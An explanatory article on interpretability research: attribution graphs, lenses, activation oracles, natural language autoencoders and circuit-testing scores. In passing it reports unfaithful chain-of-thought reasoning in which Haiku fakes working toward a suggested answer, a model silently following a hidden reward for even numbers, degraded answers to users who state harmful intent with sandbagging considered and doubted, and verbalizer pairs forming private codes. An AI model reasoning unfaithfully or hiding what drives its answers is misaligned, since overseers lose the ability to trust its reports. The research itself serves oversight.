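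The experiment does not establish how much of the original answer came through "Texas". The graph includes a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and the shortcut coexist. The graph also seems incomplete, because the researchers often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value to change an answer. If the graph had captured the whole mechanism, setting them to zero should have been enough.

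Some of the confirmations are also weak evidence. Because the researchers hold attention fixed and apply the features' known directions, suppressing "Dallas" is nearly bound to weaken any feature that "Dallas" feeds directly. Effects that continue to later steps are a stronger test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, and the Dallas case does well by that standard. But it covers only one sentence about one city, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, with no guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

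### Planning a rhyme, and other cases

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The team had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that position, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, including "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the new line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

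That figure shows how well an injected plan works, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model plans on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed these features in the other poems, or the model sometimes improvises.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the same approach to a wide range of tasks:

| Task | Intervention | Change in the answer |
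|---|---|---|
| Choose one more symptom to ask a pregnant patient about | Suppress features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt never names | From visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct or gallbladder problem |
| Complete the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | Replace a feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9 | From 1995 to 1998 |
| Give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese | Replace "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym in the right language |
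| Name the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown person | Activate features for "known answer" | From an apology to an invented sport |

The Batkin example led to an explanation of some made-up answers. In Haiku, "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. His name was familiar enough to partly activate the "known answer" features, although the model didn't have the answer. When the team suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The explanation is incomplete, however, because activating "unknown name" features on a question about Michael Jordan was not enough to make the model decline.

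Another case concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The researchers asked Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out, and told it that someone had calculated the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written reasoning consistently arrived at those. The working was therefore unfaithful, and a reader who saw only the text could not have noticed this without knowing the cosine.

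Ameisen and colleagues give a reason for caution about such results. When the model was adding 36 and 59 and they suppressed its features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, as if the final digits were 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

### How often does a graph help?

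Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. If that rate held for the bank's complaints, about three in four would go without a satisfying explanation. The cases they published are successes. When the method works, a practised user can spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually sees the overall picture within one to two hours, but the interventions take additional time. Anthropic has since used attribution graphs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

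Many of the failures involve attention. The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows a "B". It left out the step of interest, how the model picked the right date.

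Error terms can also dominate a graph. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, but the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write in odd ways, so this weakness affects some of the responses an investigator would most want to explain.

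Finally, the graphs contain only active features, but an answer sometimes depends on a feature that stayed off. If the bank's assistant declines requests unless a feature marks them as acceptable, it would have refused the pensioner because that feature was off, and the standard graph would not show this. Researchers can look for missing features by comparing two similar prompts, but they need to guess in advance which prompts to compare.

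### Wrong answers for people who say they mean harm

Anthropic's informal research notes of November 2025 describe a case in which attention was central, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers compiled 129 questions with two possible answers and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm. Adding the statements reduced Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

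The threat did not seem to change which answer the model represented as correct, since a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. The researchers also ruled out a late reversal, in which the model picks the right option and a later layer switches it. They looked at the *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up an attention step, and found that the heads that normally fetch the right option were often attending to the wrong one, so the problem had started earlier.

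An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and draws more information from the positions that match best. On ordinary questions, a query feature for needing an answer matched the "correct answer" feature in the key. When the user had stated a harmful purpose, a "refuse and redirect" feature was also active in the query. It lowered attention to positions where features for detecting harm were active, which interfered with the usual match.

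Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of certain middle-layer attention heads worked just as well, which supports the claim about where the interference happens. Few of the graph-based explanations have been tested this thoroughly. The team checked rival explanations, and the intervention corrected the behaviour across a set of questions, not only on one prompt.

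The result also makes it less likely that Haiku was strategically giving wrong answers. A model that did so reliably would score far below 50%. If the heads could no longer distinguish the options, one would expect a score near chance.

The account of how the model detects harm is incomplete. Making the wrong option look more harmful to the model raised accuracy to 81%, as the theory predicts, but making the right option look less harmful did not reliably help. The researchers suspect that several features detect harm together, and they found that the part of the activations their features miss also interacts with "refuse and redirect". They also don't know where the behaviour comes from. The base model, an earlier version without assistant training, scored 100% even with the harmful statements.

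### Whose computation does a graph explain?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an attribution graph directly explains the imitation, and explains the original model only if the imitation is faithful. They compare this to biologists studying one organism to learn about another. They argue that matching outputs cannot show that the readable parts of a transcoder correspond to anything in the original model.

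The transcoder has to meet a stricter standard than this suggests, since training compares it with the original model's MLPs at every layer and not only with the final answer. But Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a perfect match on the training data would not guarantee the same mechanism, and they give an example where the mechanisms may well differ. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produce a long chain in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features keep reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated steps into a shorter, more readable graph. If the original model does go back and forth between these features, the shorter graph is wrong about how it works.

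The best reply to the objection is that researchers measure the effects of their interventions in the original model. Haiku itself output "Sacramento". If the imitation were badly misleading, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the swapped features still belong to the transcoder.

They are right, and how much the problem shrinks depends on how demanding the interventions are. Most are fairly coarse. The researchers usually change a whole group of features, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and report the layer at which the intervention worked best. The imitation's predictions also get worse over the layers that follow a change. The Dallas swap is therefore good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step for the state, but much weaker evidence for the hundreds of individual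 connections in the full graph. Barez and colleagues list the faithfulness of such imitations among the field's open problems.

Outsiders can study the method, but they cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights have never been public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. In a collection introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups replicated and extended the work.

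### Reading intermediate concepts with the Jacobian lens

If the question is only which concepts a model represents on the way to an answer, there is now a cheaper method that needs no transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which converts an activation into a ranked list of words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers compute one table for every layer:

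*lens for layer n = average of (change in a final-layer activation ÷ small change in an activation at layer n)*

*word scores = the model's usual last step applied to (lens × activation)*

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts and includes effects on both the current token and later ones. The words at the top of the list are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from how the model uses it in a particular text.

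An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the model's last step directly to an earlier activation, skipping the layers in between. It works well in layers near the end of the model and poorly in earlier ones. Another, the *tuned lens*, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the answer and miss the steps before it.

The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, they told it to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the lens gave "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the output.

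To test whether such words affect the model's answers, the team asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the lens direction for the chosen item with the direction for one that was not among its ten most likely answers. Across 14 categories, the new item rose into the top five in 88% of trials.

Some success was to be expected, since the lens is built from effects on output words, so a further comparison is more informative. The researchers split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a part that 16 lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. The lens therefore seems to pick out the small part of a representation that the model uses when it reports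 a concept.

The lens directions account for at most 10% of the activation's total variance, depending on the layer, and in roughly the first third of the model the words are mostly noise. Age could still have played a part even if "elderly" were missing from the list, and the same limit applies to an SAE's dictionary. Unlike a graph, the lens also doesn't connect one concept to another, so each suspected step would need its own intervention.

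Some positions in the original average contribute very noisy measurements, according to Anthropic's research notes of October 2026. An improved version, the *J++ lens*, reduces this noise by sorting activations into clusters, computing a separate table for each, and combining the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also uses a modified calculation from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's evaluations, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens or the R-lens.

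Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the idea, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in his commentary. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant inside models, but cautions that it is easy to read too much into explanations fitted to the results afterwards.

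The basic form of the lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. It could show the bank "age" or "income", but not "too old to finish repaying the loan".

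## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

An explanation such as "too old to finish repaying the loan" takes several words, so some researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. *LatentQA* introduced a task in which a second language model, the decoder, receives an activation and answers open-ended questions about it. Training a decoder requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, which are hard to collect because activations come without descriptions. One solution is to instruct the model under study, for example to talk like a pirate, then record its activations and ask the decoder about the instruction.

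In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider mix of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive, and exercises in using a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it. They tested these decoders, which they called *activation oracles*, on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals. The word was not in the text that produced the activations, so the oracles weren't simply repeating that text.

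The bank could ask an oracle directly whether the assistant refused because of the customer's age. But nobody could have trained the oracle on questions like that, because nobody knows the true answers. The bank would have to hope that training on easier questions carries over.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up a story about memorable brand names. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also report hallucinations and vague answers. They note that oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle may recover the original text from the activations and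 answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Their improved training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method in May 2026 that needs neither questions nor known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

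- The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in the place where the numbers for one token would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets.
- The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final learned step converts its last activation into a guess at the original.

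If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's guess, the pair trains to minimise:

*loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²*

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the loss depends only on direction. They reason that if a model can recover an activation from its description alone, the description must contain much of the same information.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevent this in two ways.

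Training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce this list from the model's activation at the break, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Opus sees only the text, not the activations, so the verbalizer first learns to imitate Opus's guesses about the other model.

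After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer tries out descriptions and training makes the successful ones more likely. In outline, the verbalizer learns to maximise:

*reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × (drift from its word choices after the warm start)*

The drift term, the other safeguard, penalises the verbalizer for moving away from the readable style it learned from the summaries, and β sets the weight of this penalty. In practice, the researchers used the logarithm of the error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary error correction.

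Training and running a verbalizer take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The finished verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering every token of a text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A bank investigating a long conversation would have to choose which parts to run it on.

However, a new NLA may not be necessary each time the model changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly retrained versions of the original models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

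### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report how well an NLA reconstructs activations as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

*FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)*

If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the NLA's FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect NLA would score 1, and one no better than guessing the mean would score 0.

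The Anthropic NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. So a few snippets of English can carry enough information to recover well over half of the variation in a model's activations at one layer. But FVE only compares the original activations with the reconstructed ones and doesn't test the claims in the text, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of those claims are true. Nor does it mean that the missing 30% of the variation is unimportant.

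A higher score doesn't guarantee a more useful NLA either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of Anthropic's five tests of how informative the text was. Differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that better reconstruction of activations did not necessarily improve reconstruction of behaviour.

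### Known answers and hidden codes

Those five tests use cases where the researchers can tell what information an activation should contain. A grader tries to recover that information from the NLA's text. Scores rose during reinforcement learning for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions, so most of its ability on that test came from the warm start and not from learning to reconstruct activations. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The results are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that reading activations adds anything to reading the text.

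The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor, which train together, had come to rely on quirks of wording that mean nothing to a human reader. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than with the original descriptions, and the gap didn't widen over training.

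That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but some codes would survive translation. If the pair's code used "income" for age, the French version would have "revenu" in the same place, and the reconstructor could still recover the right activation.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of roughly this kind in small artificial experiments where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of those statements but still relied on the true ones, which suggests the code was private to the original pair.

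One NLA for a widely used model shows signs of this. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, swapped the reconstructors of two NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The swap made no significant difference for Qwen2.5-7B's descriptions, but for Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor recovered more from the descriptions than the replacement did on some tests.

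### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's later behaviour. They used the carrot couplet again, with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned rabbits, although the model had not yet written the word "rabbit".

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the results gave them a direction representing the edit, which they added to the model's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

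The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or broken. Simply replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failures on Opus may therefore have come partly from reading the wrong layer.

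A weakness of this experiment is that steering with a direction for "mouse" might make the model write about mice whatever it had been planning. Another test avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, while the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction, although the edit didn't name any particular answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

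### How often are the descriptions false?

NLA descriptions often include *confabulations*, which are fluent but false claims. For instance, the description of the unfinished couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt.

To measure the problem, the Anthropic team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against that text. Claims about themes were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026). For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

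Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm its findings by other methods. Repetition is a useful clue but not independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer generates all the descriptions and could repeat its mistakes.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one.

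Independent researchers Zhang and Turner found a less favourable trend when they trained an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's code and a smaller dataset. The share of the NLA's claims that were true of the text fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the text contained more useful information, but also more unsupported claims and writing defects. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic released. One judge model read only the NLA's description and had to pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options. Another judge checked the description's claims against the original text.

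| Model the NLA describes | Right continuation picked | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

These error rates need careful interpretation because a claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the model's internal state. For example, "rabbit" had no support in the first line of the couplet but was the most interesting word in the description. The judge still found many claims that were plainly wrong. When the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the Qwen NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

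It is hard to settle whether the rate of false claims stays flat for Claude. The teams' results could differ because of the models, the training data or how each team judged claims, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude.

The singer's names suggest how a false claim might help reconstruction. All three are wrong, but they convey that the text is giving someone's real name, and that the name sounds something like "Grizzell". This fits Anthropic's deletion test, in which removing a false claim related to the text did more damage than removing an unrelated one.

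Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. A few accurate fragments in the summaries may have been enough to produce this score, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA warm-started only on the part of the summaries about the last word reached 0.67.

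Dingeto came to a similar conclusion by changing one claim at a time in the Qwen NLA's descriptions. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a detectable difference to reconstruction when changed. The true figure is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. But the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the gist of the description, and many of the specific facts may not be in the activation.

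Better training may help. Lek and colleagues show that the usual training loss can fail to reward a description for useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still make a single guess. Left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the expected squared error is the same as with no description.

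Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. On three open models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a different kind of reader, an "inverter". An inverter built on a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed verbalizers matched to the larger models that produced the activations.

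### Does the text explain a state or only identify it?

So far, the checks have mostly tested claims about the text the model was reading. People usually want an NLA for claims about what the model is doing, and Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't support these. To recover an activation, the reconstructor only needs a description that identifies it, and that description doesn't have to explain what the activation does.

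Suppose an NLA described the bank assistant's state as "elderly customer asking for a loan, about to be refused because of her age". The words "elderly customer asking for a loan" might be enough to recover the activation. If so, the NLA would score just as well if the description ended with "because of her income" or gave no reason. If the reason did affect the reconstruction, it would raise the score by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the reason was true.

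Denamganaï proves a related point mathematically. Take any NLA and any rule *σ* that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "age" and "income" throughout. Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

*(reconstructor after undoing σ) applied to (σ applied to the verbalizer's text) = original reconstruction*

The swap cancels out, so the two NLAs have identical scores, but a person reading the altered one would get the wrong reason. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that the text is true. Real NLAs may not mislead people in this way, because the warm start and the penalty push them towards ordinary English. The proof also doesn't settle whether better scores tend to come with more truthful text in practice.

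Anthropic's researchers measured reconstruction, but they also edited the text, and the model's behaviour changed to match. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the state has a causal connection to the behaviour, but they think the evidence comes from the intervention and the reconstruction score adds nothing to it. They also question what the reward experiment reveals about the state. The added direction may act like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty, and the model might have responded in the same way whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs.

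Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, and their reading of the reward experiment is reasonable. But the edits are still evidence in favour of NLAs, because the descriptions led researchers to the right place and the right kind of change. They partly served as explanations, at least in those two cases. Šekrst and Geld suggest making such edits routine. An auditor would change the part of a description that says what a state does. If the reconstruction didn't change, the auditor would mark that part as unverified. If it did, the auditor would steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaved as the description implied.

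They also see a gap in Anthropic's advice to confirm NLA findings by other methods. Researchers can do this for ordinary behaviour, but they have no direct record of the truth to check against when an NLA reports a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion of being tested. Detecting such states is among the main reasons for building NLAs.

Independent experiments since then mostly support the distinction. Denamganaï took 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma and paired a true statement about each with false versions that changed one or two claims. A gain of 0% meant performing no better than with a shuffled, unrelated description, and 100% meant ranking the true statement above the alternatives every time. When the alternatives came from other conversations, the gains for Qwen ranged from 58% to 74%, so the descriptions were good at showing which conversation an activation came from.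 When the alternatives were the false versions, a language model reading the descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation itself instead, it gained 92% to 100%.

The verbalizer may not be the cause of all of this, because a single activation need not contain every detail of a conversation. Another result in the same study is harder to explain this way. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and used a second run without the hint to find out whether it had caused the model's answer. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect from the activation whether it had. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little of this information from them.

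Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied the causes of model behaviour in more natural cases. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the names were misleading the model. The researchers gathered many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Opus did no better with an NLA, activation oracles or SAEs than with the conversation alone. The result covers only what Opus could learn by reading the tools' output, because it was not allowed to use them to intervene on the model.

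The NLA's text nearly always mentioned both what the researchers changed and the behaviour it affected. But among the changes that did alter the behaviour, the text stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. For the roof-loan message, the text might well mention both the customer's age and the refusal, but the bank would still have to work out whether they were connected.

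## How is an explanation tested?

An explanation such as "the assistant refused because of the customer's age" is useful only if someone could find out that it was wrong. Suppose the bank has access to the weights of its assistant's model, and an interpretability tool has picked out a circuit that represents the customer's age and leads to the refusal. Researchers can test this claim in several ways, which differ in what they would reveal if the tool were mistaken.

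### Removing parts of the model

In an *ablation*, a researcher removes part of a model and measures how much the behaviour changes. If the age circuit is *necessary* for the refusal, removing it should weaken or eliminate the refusal, whereas if the explanation is false, the assistant should go on refusing.

Removing a part means replacing its activation with something else. The easiest choice is zero, but the model may never have produced a zero there, so its behaviour could break down for reasons unrelated to age. Another choice is the part's average activation over many texts. In *patching*, the researcher copies in the part's activation on a different input, such as the same loan request from a 35-year-old, so the part only takes values that it actually produces.

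*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit research, warns that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Readers therefore can't compare scores from two papers unless both used the same ablation method.

Removing almost anything from a model does some damage, so a drop in performance is weak evidence on its own. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of parts of the same size and the same mix of types:

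*necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model*

If a model normally gets 90% of a task right, 80% with the random set of parts removed and 40% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity score is (80 − 40)/90, or about 0.44. A false explanation should score around zero, because removing the circuit would lower accuracy no more than removing parts chosen at random.

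### Checking other behaviours

A circuit can be necessary for the refusal because the assistant needs it for everything. Removing the part of the model that handles English grammar would also stop the refusal. Researchers therefore test *specificity* by measuring the effect on control behaviours, which the explanation predicts should hardly change. Barez and colleagues propose this score:

*specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour ÷ sum of the effect sizes on the target and all the controls*

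If removing the age circuit changes loan refusals by 40 points and two control behaviours by 5 points each, the specificity is 40 out of a total change of 50 points, or 0.8. If it changes all three equally, the specificity is one third.

Many circuits do badly on this kind of test. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, from five open models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate how much each part of a model matters without removing every part in turn. Most circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs were necessary for their task, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG circuits and 5.4 for RelP circuits.

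Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples of the same task that there was hardly a common circuit to describe. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLPs, depending on the method. Preliminary experiments with circuits made of features didn't solve the problem either.

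The two methods also produced circuits with different parts. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both circuits. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An auditor who used only EAP-IG might attribute parts of a circuit to the task when they result from the method.

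### Running the circuit alone

Researchers test whether a circuit is *sufficient* by ablating everything else in the model. If the explanation is right, the circuit alone should still produce the behaviour.

The usual measure compares the model's preference between two answers. Researchers call the totals that a model computes for each token, before it turns them into probabilities, *logits*. For the bank's assistant, they could subtract the logit for "can" from the logit for "cannot" at the point where the reply commits to one or the other. The common faithfulness score is then:

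*faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)*

Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 with the circuit alone. The score is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 removes the slight preference for "cannot" that remains with everything ablated and so isn't due to the circuit. A circuit that had nothing to do with the refusal would score about 0.

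A score of 0.8 means the circuit recovers 80% of the model's preference for refusing, on average across the messages tested. It doesn't mean the explanation is right for 80% of customers, since the circuit could recover everything on some messages and nothing on others. The score can also exceed 1 if the ablation removes parts that normally push against refusing. For example, if the circuit alone gave a difference of 4.7, the score would be 1.2. An explanation that left those parts out would be missing something important.

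A high score also doesn't rule out that the rest of the model could have produced the refusal by itself. Arora and colleagues check this by ablating the circuit, keeping everything else and applying the same formula. They call the result *completeness*, which is ideally 0. If the bank's assistant still had a difference of 2.6 without the age circuit, its completeness would be (2.6 − 0.5)/3.5 = 0.6. The age circuit could produce most of the refusal, but so could the rest of the model, perhaps by using income.

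A circuit can score well on both faithfulness and completeness when the task is simple. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are" after "The parents", and found that about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both. But models often have several routes to the same answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

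Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement *behavioural* faithfulness, because the score compares only outputs. Testing a claim about the steps between input and output requires a different kind of experiment.

### Swapping states between inputs

A researcher who thinks they know the steps a model follows can write them down as a small program with named variables. The program is a *causal abstraction* of the model if each variable corresponds to some internal state, and changing the variable has the same effect on the program's output as changing the state has on the model's. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the state from one run into the other, makes the equivalent change in the program, and compares the program's output with the model's.

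*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and someone claims to have found where it stores the carried digit.

1. On 17 + 25, the program adds 7 and 5, carries 1 and gives 42.
2. On 30 + 47, it adds 0 and 7 and carries 0.
3. The researcher returns to 17 + 25 and sets the program's carried digit to 0. The program now gives 32.
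4. The researcher copies the supposed "carry" state from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25.

If the claim is right, the model should also answer 32. If the state is unrelated to carrying, the answer should stay at 42 or change to a number other than 32. The score is the share of input pairs on which the program and the model give the same answer after the swap.

Mueller and colleagues found little support for the claim when they searched for a carry state in two open models. The results were at chance for Gemma-2 2B and showed only faint signs of success for Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that the models may store this variable in a form their methods couldn't find, or may not have it at all. A model can add without using the school method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

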